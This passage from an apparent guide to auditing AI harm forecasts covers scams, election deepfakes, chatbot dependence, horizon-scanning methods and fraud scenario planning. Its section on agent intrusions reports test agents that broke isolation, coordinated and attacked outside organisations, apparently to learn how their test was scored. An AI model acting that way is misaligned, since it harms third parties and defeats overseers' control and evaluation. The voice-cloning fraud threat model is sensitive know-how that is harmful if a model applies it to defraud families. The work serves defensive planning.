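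They listed scams, disinformation, help with malicious code, surveillance and excessive trust in chatbots as anticipated. They were unusually specific about scams, pointing out that sending email was already almost free, so a language model would help mainly by personalising messages and keeping up a conversation with the victim. The golf scam closely fits the prediction about personalised messages. The evidence on surveillance is weaker. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI said users linked to Chinese actors had asked for help with monitoring social media and profiling dissidents. This is evidence of an attempt, but it does not show what happened to any dissident.

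| Warning | Mechanism | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Largely right for personalised fraud and voice imitation | No figure to score | One probable voice fraud within five years; cyberattacks hard to score |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Right for later models, with too much weight on long articles | Too high for GPT-2 | Too early |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Right for scams, partly right for chatbot dependence | No figure to score | No dates to score |

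### Comparing what experts list with what the news records

These warnings came from a few dozen people. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) attempted a much broader comparison of the risks that developers describe, the risks that researchers list and the harms in the AI Incident Database.

Rao and colleagues took their evidence about developers from Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In July 2024 they downloaded about 460,000 model cards, which are documents describing what a model does and where it may fail. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the standard template unfilled. They used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the completed sections, though many of these mentions were copied from other cards. Their evidence about researchers came from MIT's AI Risk Repository,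 which lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. Their data on harms came from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. The table shows the share of each source that falls into five of their seven categories.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' listed risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
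| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of what developers wrote was about bias and toxic output (44%) or technical failures (37%). These concerns were justified, since the two categories made up 27% and 24% of the incidents. Developers wrote far less about how other people might misuse a model, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. A planner who relied on model cards to learn about misuse would miss much of it.

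Rao and colleagues also conclude that researchers overlook malicious use, but the evidence for that is weaker. The difference between 17% and 22% is small, and it may partly arise because human coders classified the researchers' risks while a language model classified the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on risks that humans had already classified, it agreed with the humans 83% of the time. When it disagreed, it most often chose malicious use.

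They also interpret similar gaps in different ways. They call malicious use a blind spot because it is more common among incidents than in researchers' lists, but they credit researchers with foresight on socioeconomic harm, which is much rarer among incidents than in the lists. Both readings may be correct, but the percentages cannot establish either, because how often researchers mention a harm is not a prediction of how often it will occur.

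A framework usually lists each risk once, however common its author expects it to be. When a researcher lists ten risks, including fraud, fraud has a 10% share. If fraud later makes up 60% of incidents, the researcher has missed nothing, because they never estimated how common fraud would be. Shares also have to add up to 100%, so a new paper on environmental damage lowers the share for fraud even if nobody has become less worried about fraud. And many of the incidents happened before the researchers and developers wrote their lists, so the comparison is not between earlier predictions and later events.

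The figure for socioeconomic harm is also low because slow harms rarely reach the news, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that AI translation cuts the income of 50,000 translators by 4% a year for five years. They end up earning about 18% less, yet there may never be a specific incident for a journalist to report. A fake video of a politician, by contrast, can enter the database within a week. The database's 4% figure for socioeconomic harm is therefore very weak evidence about whether researchers worry too much about jobs.

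### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Many countries held national elections in 2024, and officials and journalists widely feared that deepfakes would mislead voters. Defense One (2024) reported that in March Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence, said AI might have played a critical role in Slovakia's September 2023 election. Shortly before that vote, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging it, and his party lost. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that this account is too simple, because many Slovak voters were already susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation.

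The feared technique did appear in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But later studies did not find effects as large as people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For the deceptive cases, they judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Stockwell and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, although it had inflamed political debate. According to Defense One, OpenAI judged in May 2024 that none of the influence campaigns it had found on its own service had achieved much impact.

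The warnings correctly described the mechanism but, as far as anyone can tell, overestimated its scale. Small effects are hard to detect. If 5% of voters hear a fake recording and one in a hundred of those changes their vote, the result shifts by 0.05 percentage points. That might decide a very close race, but an opinion poll of 2,000 people, with a margin of error of about two points, could not detect it. The studies make a large effect unlikely, but they provide little evidence about small effects or about more persuasive systems built since. The warnings also gave platforms and election officials time to prepare, which may have helped limit the harm.

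Li and colleagues found that political manipulation is nevertheless common among recorded incidents, so a planner who measured damage by counting incidents would overestimate the damage it does.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Concern about chatbot dependence dates to the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Weidinger and colleagues returned to the problem in 2021. In their example, an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot falsely claims to be a qualified therapist. They cited evidence that people treat a humanlike chatbot socially, even when they know it is a machine, and tell it more about themselves. They also said that there was little research on how people interact with powerful language systems.

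OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI defined these signs and did the counting itself. With the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures show that many people in difficulty talk to the chatbot, but not that it caused their difficulty, since any population of that size includes many people with a mental illness.

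The lawsuits make stronger claims. The mother of the fourteen-year-old whose death the previous section described sued Character.AI in October 2024. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI disputes this. Gizmodo mentions media reports that link ChatGPT to violent incidents, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. These causal claims are allegations. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' claims, but a settlement does not decide whether a claim was true.

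Whatever a court decides, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models' safety performance can get worse in long conversations, as Gizmodo also reports. This matters because the people who depend most on a chatbot may have the longest conversations with it. In their discussion of humanlike chatbots, Weidinger and colleagues had stressed a different mechanism, in which users overestimate the system's competence.

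In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to use a chatbot by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result doesn't show whether heavier use caused these differences, and four weeks is too short to show long-term effects.

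The early warning therefore identified a real concern, but it gave no scale or date and did not lead to enough research. A long study begun in 2021 could have measured people's loneliness before they first used ChatGPT, which is no longer possible for those who already use it.

### Intrusions by AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For years, the idea that an agent might break into someone's computers without being told to was a thought experiment. Part of the reasoning behind it was well established. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, described how a system trained to earn a high score may do so in ways its designers never intended.

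One such intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, when somebody attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

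Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. Its Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In response to these cases, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

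These events began as safety tests, which would not normally count as real cases, but they count here because the agents reached the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part. The companies' own accounts are good evidence that the breaches happened, because the companies had little reason to invent them, though they had some reason to play down the damage.

The 2016 description fits METR's finding about the agents' aim, but it included no date and did not cover hundreds of agents acting together. The later warnings would not have helped much. Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which a person or organisation meant to do harm, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on abilities several years away. Both limits were sensible for a single paper, but a planner who compiles a list of harms from such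 papers will miss the same risks unless somebody records what each paper excluded.

### Recurring errors and selective memory

The most consistent error in these records is one of emphasis. Forecasters often named the right kind of misuse but imagined it involving elections, state leaders and propaganda, while much of the documented harm involves defrauding or humiliating private people. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) describes a similar pattern in 35 research papers whose authors had to describe their work's possible impact. Some recognised harm only in war, government or mass disaster, and overlooked less powerful people a system might affect. Others said their work was theoretical and left the consequences to whoever applied it.

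Forecasters were also better at predicting how harms would happen than when. GPT-2 could produce plausible text years before misuse became widespread, which happened only after models improved and became easy to use. To predict when a harm will arrive, planners should therefore track who can use a capability and at what price, as well as whether it exists. A later section covers how well forecasters predict the capabilities themselves.

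Public attention was a poor guide to where research was needed. Election deepfakes received a lot of attention, but no study has found that they had a large effect on a result. Chatbot dependence received little, and researchers now lack the measurements they most want. This comparison is only suggestive, because it relies on cases that people still discuss.

Memory can badly distort an audit, even when every remembered case is real. Suppose experts issued 100 warnings and 10 came true, so they were right 10% of the time. An admirer who remembers 8 of the successes and 9 of the failures will conclude that they were right 47% of the time. A sceptic who remembers 2 of the successes and 30 of the failures will put the figure at 6%.

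Hindsight also makes past forecasts harder to judge. Boyarskaya and colleagues point out that a harm can be difficult to foresee even when it later seems obvious. Someone who has read about the 2026 intrusions will find passages in old papers that seem to anticipate them, but that no reader at the time would have singled out. The opposite mistake is to count a warning as false when nobody has checked whether the harm occurred.

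A better audit fixes its sample before anyone checks the outcomes. The scorer might take all 21 risks from Weidinger and colleagues and have two people judge each one independently. Both must be able to answer "not yet known", which will often be correct for slow harms. The scorer then draws a random sample of documented harms and searches earlier papers for any warning of them. Suppose 12 of 20 warnings came true, but only 12 of 30 documented harms had appeared in any warning. The experts' warnings would have been right 60% of the time, but they would have missed 60% of the sampled harms.

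## Searching for harms that are not yet on the list

An audit of past warnings can show how many harms experts missed, but only after those harms have occurred. To find harms sooner, planners have to look beyond existing lists. They will still miss some because nobody yet understands the mechanism, as was once true of the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. A good search finds more of the harms that someone, such as a helpline worker or a fraud investigator, already knows about but has no reason to report to researchers.

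### A horizon-scanning procedure

Horizon scanning is a regular, organised search of many sources for early signs of change. It starts with a scope and a time span. "Harms from AI" is too broad to search. With a narrower scope, such as "harms to adults who ask chatbots for personal advice, in one country, that could become common within five years", scanners know what to read and what to ignore. They should also write down what the scope leaves out, so that nobody later assumes they looked for harms there and found none.

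The scanners then choose sources that get their information about harms in different ways, so newsletters that summarise the same papers count as one source. A reasonable minimum is one source close to each of four groups: the people who build AI systems, those who use them, those who misuse them, and those who deal with the consequences.

The scanner logs anything that looks like a weak signal, which is an early and ambiguous sign that a new harm may be developing. Suppose a worker at a domestic abuse refuge mentions that a client's partner read her chatbot history and discovered that she was planning to leave. The scanner records the date, the source and what the worker said, and keeps any interpretation in a separate column. The log can also borrow the coding scheme in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares companies' risk disclosures with AI incidents. The scheme has categories for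 who would be harmed, whose AI would do the harm, and whether the harm arises from the system's capabilities, from people's interaction with it, or at the level of society.

Next, the scanners group signals that share a mechanism, even if the wording and the victims differ. A report of an employer reading an employee's chats on a work laptop belongs with the refuge worker's report, because in both cases somebody with access to the device reads what the user told the chatbot in confidence. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reduced 478 cases to 261 by merging incidents with comparable causes and outcomes. Scanners should keep a count of the independent reports in each group, because reports from three separate refuges are better evidence than a report from one.

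Somebody who did not log the signal should then challenge it. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) points out that a weak signal depends on human interpretation, and that nobody can be sure what it means until the trend appears or fails to appear. One of its examples is a surge in internet searches about conjunctivitis, which could mean an outbreak or just that a television presenter had a red eye. In the refuge case, a sceptic would say that controlling partners read diaries and text messages long before chatbots existed. The scanner might reply that people tell a chatbot things they would never put in a text message, and that the chat history keeps it all in one searchable place.

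AI can help with the reading, but it may not be good at questioning whether a possible signal is real. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) warns that AI systems may find patterns that are just noise, bias or artefacts of how the data were collected, and recommends presenting the patterns as hypotheses for experts to review. In the work on infectious diseases, an AI model was asked whether an observation was a weak signal. It did not answer directly, but then treated the observation as one.

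Finally, the scanners decide whether each group of signals should be dismissed, watched or studied. They dismiss a signal if it has an ordinary explanation or falls outside the scope, and record the reason in case the signal returns. If a signal is plausible but rests on a single report, they watch it and set a date to review it. A signal deserves study if independent sources describe the same mechanism and a small project could show whether it is real. For example, if a second refuge in another city reported the same thing, the planner could ask 20 refuges one question within a month.

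These first studies must be cheap because most of them will find nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a team logs 200 signals a year and 10 are early signs of real harms. If the challenge keeps 80% of those 10 and 20% of the others, the team will study 46 signals, of which only 8 point to real harms.

### What each source can and cannot reveal

| Source | What it may show early | What it tends to miss |
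|---|---|---|
| Research papers | New abilities and attacks, in enough detail to repeat them | Whether anyone uses them outside a laboratory |
| Criminal forums, as police report them | Tools on sale, prices and shared methods | Private groups, lone offenders and harms that are legal |
| Support workers | Harm to people who avoid publicity or don't realise that AI played a part | People who never ask for help |
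| User complaints | Faults that annoy or hurt customers | Harm to non-users, and harm that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Incident reports | Events with a date, a victim and a public account | Slow or private harms |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of chatbot use | Changes in what large numbers of people ask for | Rare uses, and whatever happens after the conversation |

Most of these sources would miss the refuge case. A security paper might show that an app leaves its history unlocked, but not that a violent man had exploited this. The woman would be unwise to complain to the company from a device her partner reads. A newspaper story could put her in danger, so the case would probably never reach an incident database.

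Police accounts of criminal forums are better for finding harms that involve a tool or service somebody sells. A falling price for a voice-cloning service, for instance, suggests that less skilled criminals will soon be able to use it. But sellers exaggerate, and criminals discuss many things they never do, as early forum posts about GPT-2 showed. Police also tend to publish their findings after an investigation ends, which can be years after the method first appeared.

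Chatbot companies can study how people use their products without having staff read individual conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, a program groups similar summaries, and analysts see only the groups above a minimum size. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. The method can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, as OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-3 did.

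The minimum size protects privacy, but it also hides rare harms. If analysts see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, a harm that appears in 600 out of 10 million will not show up. Lowering the minimum would reveal it, but would also make individual users easier to recognise. The analysis also covers only conversations that a company holds, so it excludes conversations with models that people run on their own computers. In the refuge case, it might show that many people ask for advice about leaving a partner, but not who read the answers afterwards.

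Support workers are the most promising source for that case, though they see a very unusual group, so their reports are weak evidence about chatbot users in general. Planners can learn more by regularly asking them an open question, such as what clients have mentioned this month that was new, than by asking whether they have seen any AI harms. This is because a worker may not think of a partner reading someone's chats, for example, as an AI harm.

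### The Futures Wheel

Unlike scanning, which finds changes that have already begun, the Futures Wheel is a method for working out consequences that have not yet occurred. Participants write a development in the middle of a sheet of paper and ask what would happen next if it occurred. They write the answers around it as first-order effects, then ask the same question about each answer. Three rounds are usually enough.

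Suppose the development is a chatbot that remembers everything its user has ever said. A first-order effect is that people in abusive relationships tell it about plans they have told nobody else. A second-order effect is that controlling partners demand to see the history. A third-order effect is that refuges warn their clients against chatbots, so people who can't safely make a phone call lose a source of advice. This harms even people whose partners have never looked at their chats, and a researcher who tested only the chatbot's answers would miss it. A real wheel has many such branches, and a full scenario would add the actors, the conditions and the evidence needed to test one branch.

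Fröhling and colleagues tested whether AI could do this work. They chose four uses of AI at different stages of development: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a "death app" that would match providers of assisted dying with people who want to end their lives. Companion chatbots are already widespread, while the death app is only an idea.

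Each run used six agents, which were copies of a language model that worked separately, each with a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks rather than benefits. The researchers did 30 runs for each use. The agents produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the use, and removing benefits and duplicates left 27 to 47 unique risks.

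For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each completed a Futures Wheel on their own, and 18 people in each group could ask an AI for suggestions. Another 290 experts rated the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Of these experts, 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the people's. Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven specialists in relevant fields.

The agents wrote about institutions. For the griefbot, they predicted that lawsuits over AI avatars would overload courts around the world. Experts working without AI found only 7 to 17 risks per use. These were mostly narrower in reach, but raters thought them more likely. Laypeople found 14 to 20, and theirs tended to be blunt and personal, such as losing one's job or no longer knowing what is real. With AI suggestions, the experts' total rose to 23 to 32.

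Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. In the last round, the agents' instructions asked for consequences with a wide effect on society, which helps explain why raters classed 93% of the agents' risks as systemic. The agents also had 30 attempts at each use, which no human participant had.

The seven specialists found several risks on the agents' lists that they had not considered, and added 19 that the agents had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether the information would ever reach a school or the police. This question is a more useful lead for a researcher than the risk of overloaded courts, because it identifies a victim and a point at which protection could fail.

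Raters gave the agents' risks average likelihood scores between 3.57 and 3.84 out of 5. These scores don't show that the harms will occur, because nobody has compared them with outcomes, and the death app has none yet. The scores also can't be read as probabilities, since one rater may give a 4 to any harm they consider more than 50% likely and another to any harm that would not surprise them.

A chain of consequences can seem more likely than it is, because each step makes the next easier to imagine. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 34% chance of happening. The ratings are most useful for deciding which ideas to examine first.

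### AHA!, Farsight and RiskLens

People who fill in a Futures Wheel may forget someone the system affects. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid to try to prevent this. Each row is a person or group with a stake in the system, and each column is a way the system can go wrong. For a hiring system, one cell pairs the applicant with a wrongful rejection, and another pairs the applicant's family with the same error. *AHA!* turns each cell into the start of a short story that puts the reader in that person's place. Online workers and a language model then complete the story by describing a harm.

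With five AI systems and 98 workers, AHA! produced 4,113 examples. The workers and the model contributed similar numbers of unique harms but different types, so the combined list was more varied than either alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found some harms they believed they would not have thought of. They disagreed about whether to use such a tool before or after thinking independently, and noted that it shifts the work from having ideas to reviewing them. Reading all 4,113 examples at 30 seconds each would take about 34 hours. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) add in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* that the published description gives little insight into how AHA! works internally, which makes it harder to build on.

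Farsight is meant for people who are building an application and may not be thinking about harm. It works inside the software where they write prompts for a language model. When someone starts building a therapy chatbot, for example, Farsight shows news reports from the AI Incident Database about similar applications and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. The user can edit these suggestions.

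*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether its tool also improves people's own thinking about harms. Forty-two people who build generative AI applications first listed the harms that an email summariser might cause. Each then worked on a different task with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a guide that combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with a published taxonomy. Afterwards, they listed harms for an article summariser without help. On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms than in their first list, those who had used the simpler version named 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer, which is effectively no change.

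The last task came in the same session as the first and closely resembled it, so the result does not show that the improvement lasts. The improvement was also only in the number of harms, as their average likelihood and severity, judged by seven raters, stayed the same. The raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is another reason not to treat the scores in the Futures Wheel study as forecasts.

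*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) starts from reported harms and looks for new products in which they could recur. It describes products and incidents by the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A model then ranks incidents for each product, using both the matching features and the similarity of the written descriptions. For an email marketing tool, it recommended an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions chose a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

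The judge, a language model called GPT-4o, preferred the recommendation from RiskLens in 86% of 246 comparisons of this kind. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the figure partly reflects how consistent GPT-4o's judgments are. The researchers checked 50 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of them, which is reassuring, though they were assessing their own system.

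Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people to plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. The participants thought their revised plans were better, but the study had no control group, and some might have improved their plans simply by returning to them after an hour.

None of these evaluations tested whether a tool had found a harm before it occurred. A fairer test would give a tool only the information available in, say, 2021 and count how many later harms it found. This is difficult with language models because their training data may include news about those harms.

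RiskLens can show that an old harm threatens a new product, but it cannot discover a harm that has never happened. AHA! and Farsight can suggest such harms, though their language models tend to recombine ideas from their training data. A planner could use RiskLens to compare a new product with past failures and AHA! to check that no affected group has been left out.

### Taxonomies and affected people

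A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories of harm, such as discrimination, privacy and misinformation, and is useful for checking coverage. Fröhling and colleagues sorted their agents' risks into six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal) and found no environmental risks. An empty row in a table makes this gap easier to notice than it would be in a long list of plausible sentences.

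The same categories can also narrow what people think of. Boyarskaya and colleagues argue that general checklists often ignore differences among applications and among the people they affect, and that the assumptions behind these checklists usually stay hidden. Someone working through a list of 20 categories may feel finished after finding one example for each. The guide's result in the Farsight study fits this concern but doesn't prove it, because the guide was a long document and the alternatives were interactive tools. However, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports a classroom study in which teams applied existing assessment forms to imaginary video chatbots, and concludes that such forms could help people imagine harms.

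Both findings are compatible with introducing a taxonomy only after participants have named harms without one. Participants would then use it to look for gaps, and finally return to open discussion of whatever is missing.

People affected by a system, who are not always its users, can supply details that no taxonomy contains. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention academics whom students rate online and musicians whose work a streaming service recommends. For the refuge case, a planner might invite women who have left abusive partners. One whose partner checked her phone every evening might object to a developer's obvious remedy, a button that deletes the chat history, because an empty history would itself have made him suspicious.

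It is better to ask participants first how they use their devices, whom they hide things from and what they have stopped doing, and to introduce AI afterwards. A session that opens with a list of AI risks will mostly collect opinions about that list. Organisers should pay participants, avoid asking them to relive an assault, and let them see and correct what goes into the log.

Eight people in a room can't represent everyone in their situation, and those in the greatest danger often can't attend. Participants' experience is also with present technology, so they may need help picturing a system that doesn't exist yet. The log's record of who would be harmed is a first list of people to invite, but it leaves out anyone the scanners haven't thought of. One remedy is to ask each participant who else should have been there.

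### Signs of a poor search, and when to stop

Near-duplicates are the easiest fault to miss because they make a list look thorough. In the Futures Wheel study, the final list of 21 risks for the companion chatbot includes three separate entries about burdens on healthcare, one from deteriorating health, one from declining mental health, and one from more mental health emergencies. Software had already removed duplicates from the list, but these entries were worded differently enough to remain. A person who grouped them by mechanism would probably merge them into one.

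A list may also contain only familiar harms. The planner can measure this by comparing the list with a published collection such as MIT's AI Risk Repository. If 48 of 50 entries are already there, the search has mostly summarized other people's work. That summary can be useful, but the search was meant to find harms that are not yet listed.

The most serious fault in an entry is the lack of a victim or a mechanism. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool whose instructions to a language model contrast a bad example, "Creates bias in the system", with a good one, "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". A researcher could test the second claim but would not know how to start testing the first. Another entry for the companion chatbot predicts that cybersecurity threats will multiply and disrupt international digital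 commerce, without explaining how the chatbot would contribute. Researchers should remove such an entry if nobody can rewrite it to say who would be harmed and how.

A planner also needs a stopping rule, since another round will nearly always produce more sentences. One workable rule is to stop using a method when two consecutive rounds each add less than 5% to the total number of distinct harms. The planner sets the threshold in advance and counts harms only after merging duplicates. The table shows an invented search with five similar workshops.

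| Workshop | Harms named | New after merging | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 28 | 11 | 35 |
| 3 | 31 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 29 | 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 42 |

The third workshop increased the total number of harms by 14%, while the fourth and fifth each added about 2.5%, so the planner stops after the fifth. The planner can check this decision with a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. It estimates the chance that the next harm mentioned will be new by dividing the number of harms mentioned only once by the total number of mentions. If 6 of the 42 harms were mentioned only once, and there were 148 mentions in total, that chance is about 4%.

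Both calculations apply only to further searching with the same method. In the Futures Wheel study, the number of unique risks levelled off after about 20 runs, although the agents had not produced any environmental risks. Another hundred runs would probably not have helped, but a conversation with an environmental engineer might have. When a method levels off, the planner should try a different kind of source, and end the whole search only when two new kinds of source in a row add almost nothing or the budget runs out. This rule also weights every harm equally, so if an otherwise unproductive round turns up one very grave harm, the planner should search further around that harm before stopping.

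## Building scenarios that research can test

Planners often describe a harm in a single line, such as "criminals will use AI to impersonate relatives and steal money". Researchers can't test that line because it doesn't specify who does what, or what might stop them. In scenario analysis, the planner adds this detail by working out several plausible futures, and asks what each would imply for a decision due now.

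A scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held, whereas a forecast gives the probability that something will happen. "If cloned voices cost almost nothing and banks add no checks, ordinary families will lose money to fake relatives" can be a useful scenario even if banks do add checks. As Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) explain in *Anticipating Impacts*, people who write scenarios aim for plausibility rather than prediction. This makes scenarios hard to refute, which can let a careless planner avoid scrutiny. But researchers can test the links inside a scenario. For example, they can find out today how often people recognise a cloned voice, whatever banks do later.

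### Choosing the contrasts

Building a scenario starts with identifying the decision it should inform. Suppose a foundation can fund a few projects on impersonation fraud, in which a criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts. The projects would start in January 2027, and the foundation wants the results in use by 2032. A scenario set in 2050 would not affect which projects the foundation chooses, so the planner leaves it out.

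The planner then separates trends that will probably hold in every future from developments that could go either way. Parents will still want to help a child in trouble, people will have years of recordings online, and instant payments will be hard to recall. These belong in every scenario. Two other matters are less certain:

- **The cost of a convincing fake.** Short voice clones are already cheap, so "convincing" here means a live call that would fool a close relative for ten minutes and get past detection software.
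- **The strength of identity checks.** This covers whatever a bank, a phone company or a family does to confirm who is asking before money moves.

Ten uncertainties with two values each would give 1,024 combinations, too many to write out, so the planner picks the two that would most affect the decision, which gives four futures. To compare them, suppose an attempt costs the criminal either €200 or €1, and 2% of attempts succeed against weak checks but only 0.1% against strong ones. These figures are invented. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the average sum a criminal must steal from each victim to break even.

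| | Weak checks | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| Costly fakes | €10,000 | €200,000 |
| Cheap fakes | €50 | €1,000 |

If fakes are expensive to make and checks are weak, criminals concentrate on people who can send at least €10,000, such as company finance staff and wealthy pensioners. A gang may spend a week studying one target, and most families never receive a fake call.

When fakes are expensive to make and identity checks are strong, impersonation is rarely profitable. Criminals return to schemes in which the real account holder passes the check and willingly sends the money, such as romance and investment scams. The checks cause some of the remaining harm, for example when a widower without a smartphone is unable to access his savings.

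Because fakes are cheap and checks are weak, scammers can profit from calling almost anyone. Each victim may lose only a few hundred euros, and many never report it. Families also stop trusting phone calls, so parents hang up when a hospital calls about a real accident.

When fakes are cheap and checks are strong, 999 attempts in 1,000 fail, but the fraud is still profitable if the average victim loses more than €1,000. The cost of fakes has fallen by a factor of 200, while the checks have become only 20 times as effective. Criminals look for ways around the checks, such as the procedure for customers who have lost their phones. The people most at risk are those whom banks exempt from the checks because they can't use the app.

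The planner can now compare possible projects across the four futures.

| Project | Costly fakes, weak checks | Costly fakes, strong checks | Cheap fakes, weak checks | Cheap fakes, strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly survey of fraud victims and how criminals reached them | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Trials of ways to make people pause and call back | Useful | Partly useful | Useful | Useful |
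| Identity checks that work without a smartphone | Partly useful | Useful | Partly useful | Useful |
| Software that detects cloned voices | Partly useful | Little use | Useful | Partly useful |

The survey is the easiest to justify, since it helps in all four futures and nobody can collect the 2027 figures in 2030. The detection software could be the best investment if the future with cheap fakes and weak checks were likely and very harmful. Judging that requires numerical estimates of likelihood and severity, which the table doesn't include.

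The break-even figures also rest on assumptions that the planner should write next to them, including that rich victims are as easy to fool as poor ones and that a gang can launder whatever it steals. If either of these is wrong, the descriptions of the futures may change.

Finally, the planner asks what people would observe in 2028 that could show which of these futures was developing. The share of fraud attempts that end in a payment would help to distinguish the two futures with cheap fakes. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 2,000 would succeed against weak checks and about 100 against strong ones. A rise in attempts would be a poor guide because it fits both futures. The price of a calling service on criminal forums would help to distinguish cheap fakes from costly ones.

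### From a scenario to a threat model

A threat model describes who could cause the harm in one scenario, the steps they would take, and whom they would target. In the scenario with cheap fakes and weak checks, the actors might be five people with no technical training who rent an AI calling service and target a woman whose daughter posts videos online.

| Step | What the gang needs | What might stop it | A question researchers could answer |
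|---|---|---|---|
| Find the victim | A link between the daughter and her mother's phone number | Private accounts and unlisted numbers | How often can an AI agent find the link on public pages? |
| Copy the voice | A short recording of the daughter | Safeguards in voice-cloning services | How many services check that the speaker has agreed? |
| Hold the conversation | A system that can improvise answers | The mother's doubts | Which questions expose a fake? |
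| Obtain the payment | A transfer within minutes | A delay at the bank, or a call to the daughter | How many people cancel if they have to wait an hour? |
| Collect the money | Bank accounts in other people's names | Banks that freeze suspicious accounts | How many payments can one account take? |

Collecting the money may limit voice-cloning scams more than the quality of the cloned voice, which gets much of the public discussion. If a gang can make a hundred times as many calls but can't find more people to lend it bank accounts, thefts will grow much less than calls. Research on those accounts would then protect people even if the cloned voices were perfect.

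Writing out the steps also reveals more victims. The mother loses money, the daughter has had her voice stolen, and a student who lent the gang an account may be prosecuted without having understood the scheme.

### Working backwards from a harm

A planner can also start with the damage and repeatedly ask what must have happened just before it. Suppose 10,000 households lose money to callers posing as relatives in one weekend. At a success rate of 2%, the criminals must have made 500,000 calls. If each call lasted five minutes, they needed nearly 42,000 hours of conversation, or about 870 simultaneous calls for 48 hours. Few gangs could hire that many people, so an AI system must have done most of the talking. If banks freeze each receiving account after 20 payments, the criminals also needed 500 accounts.

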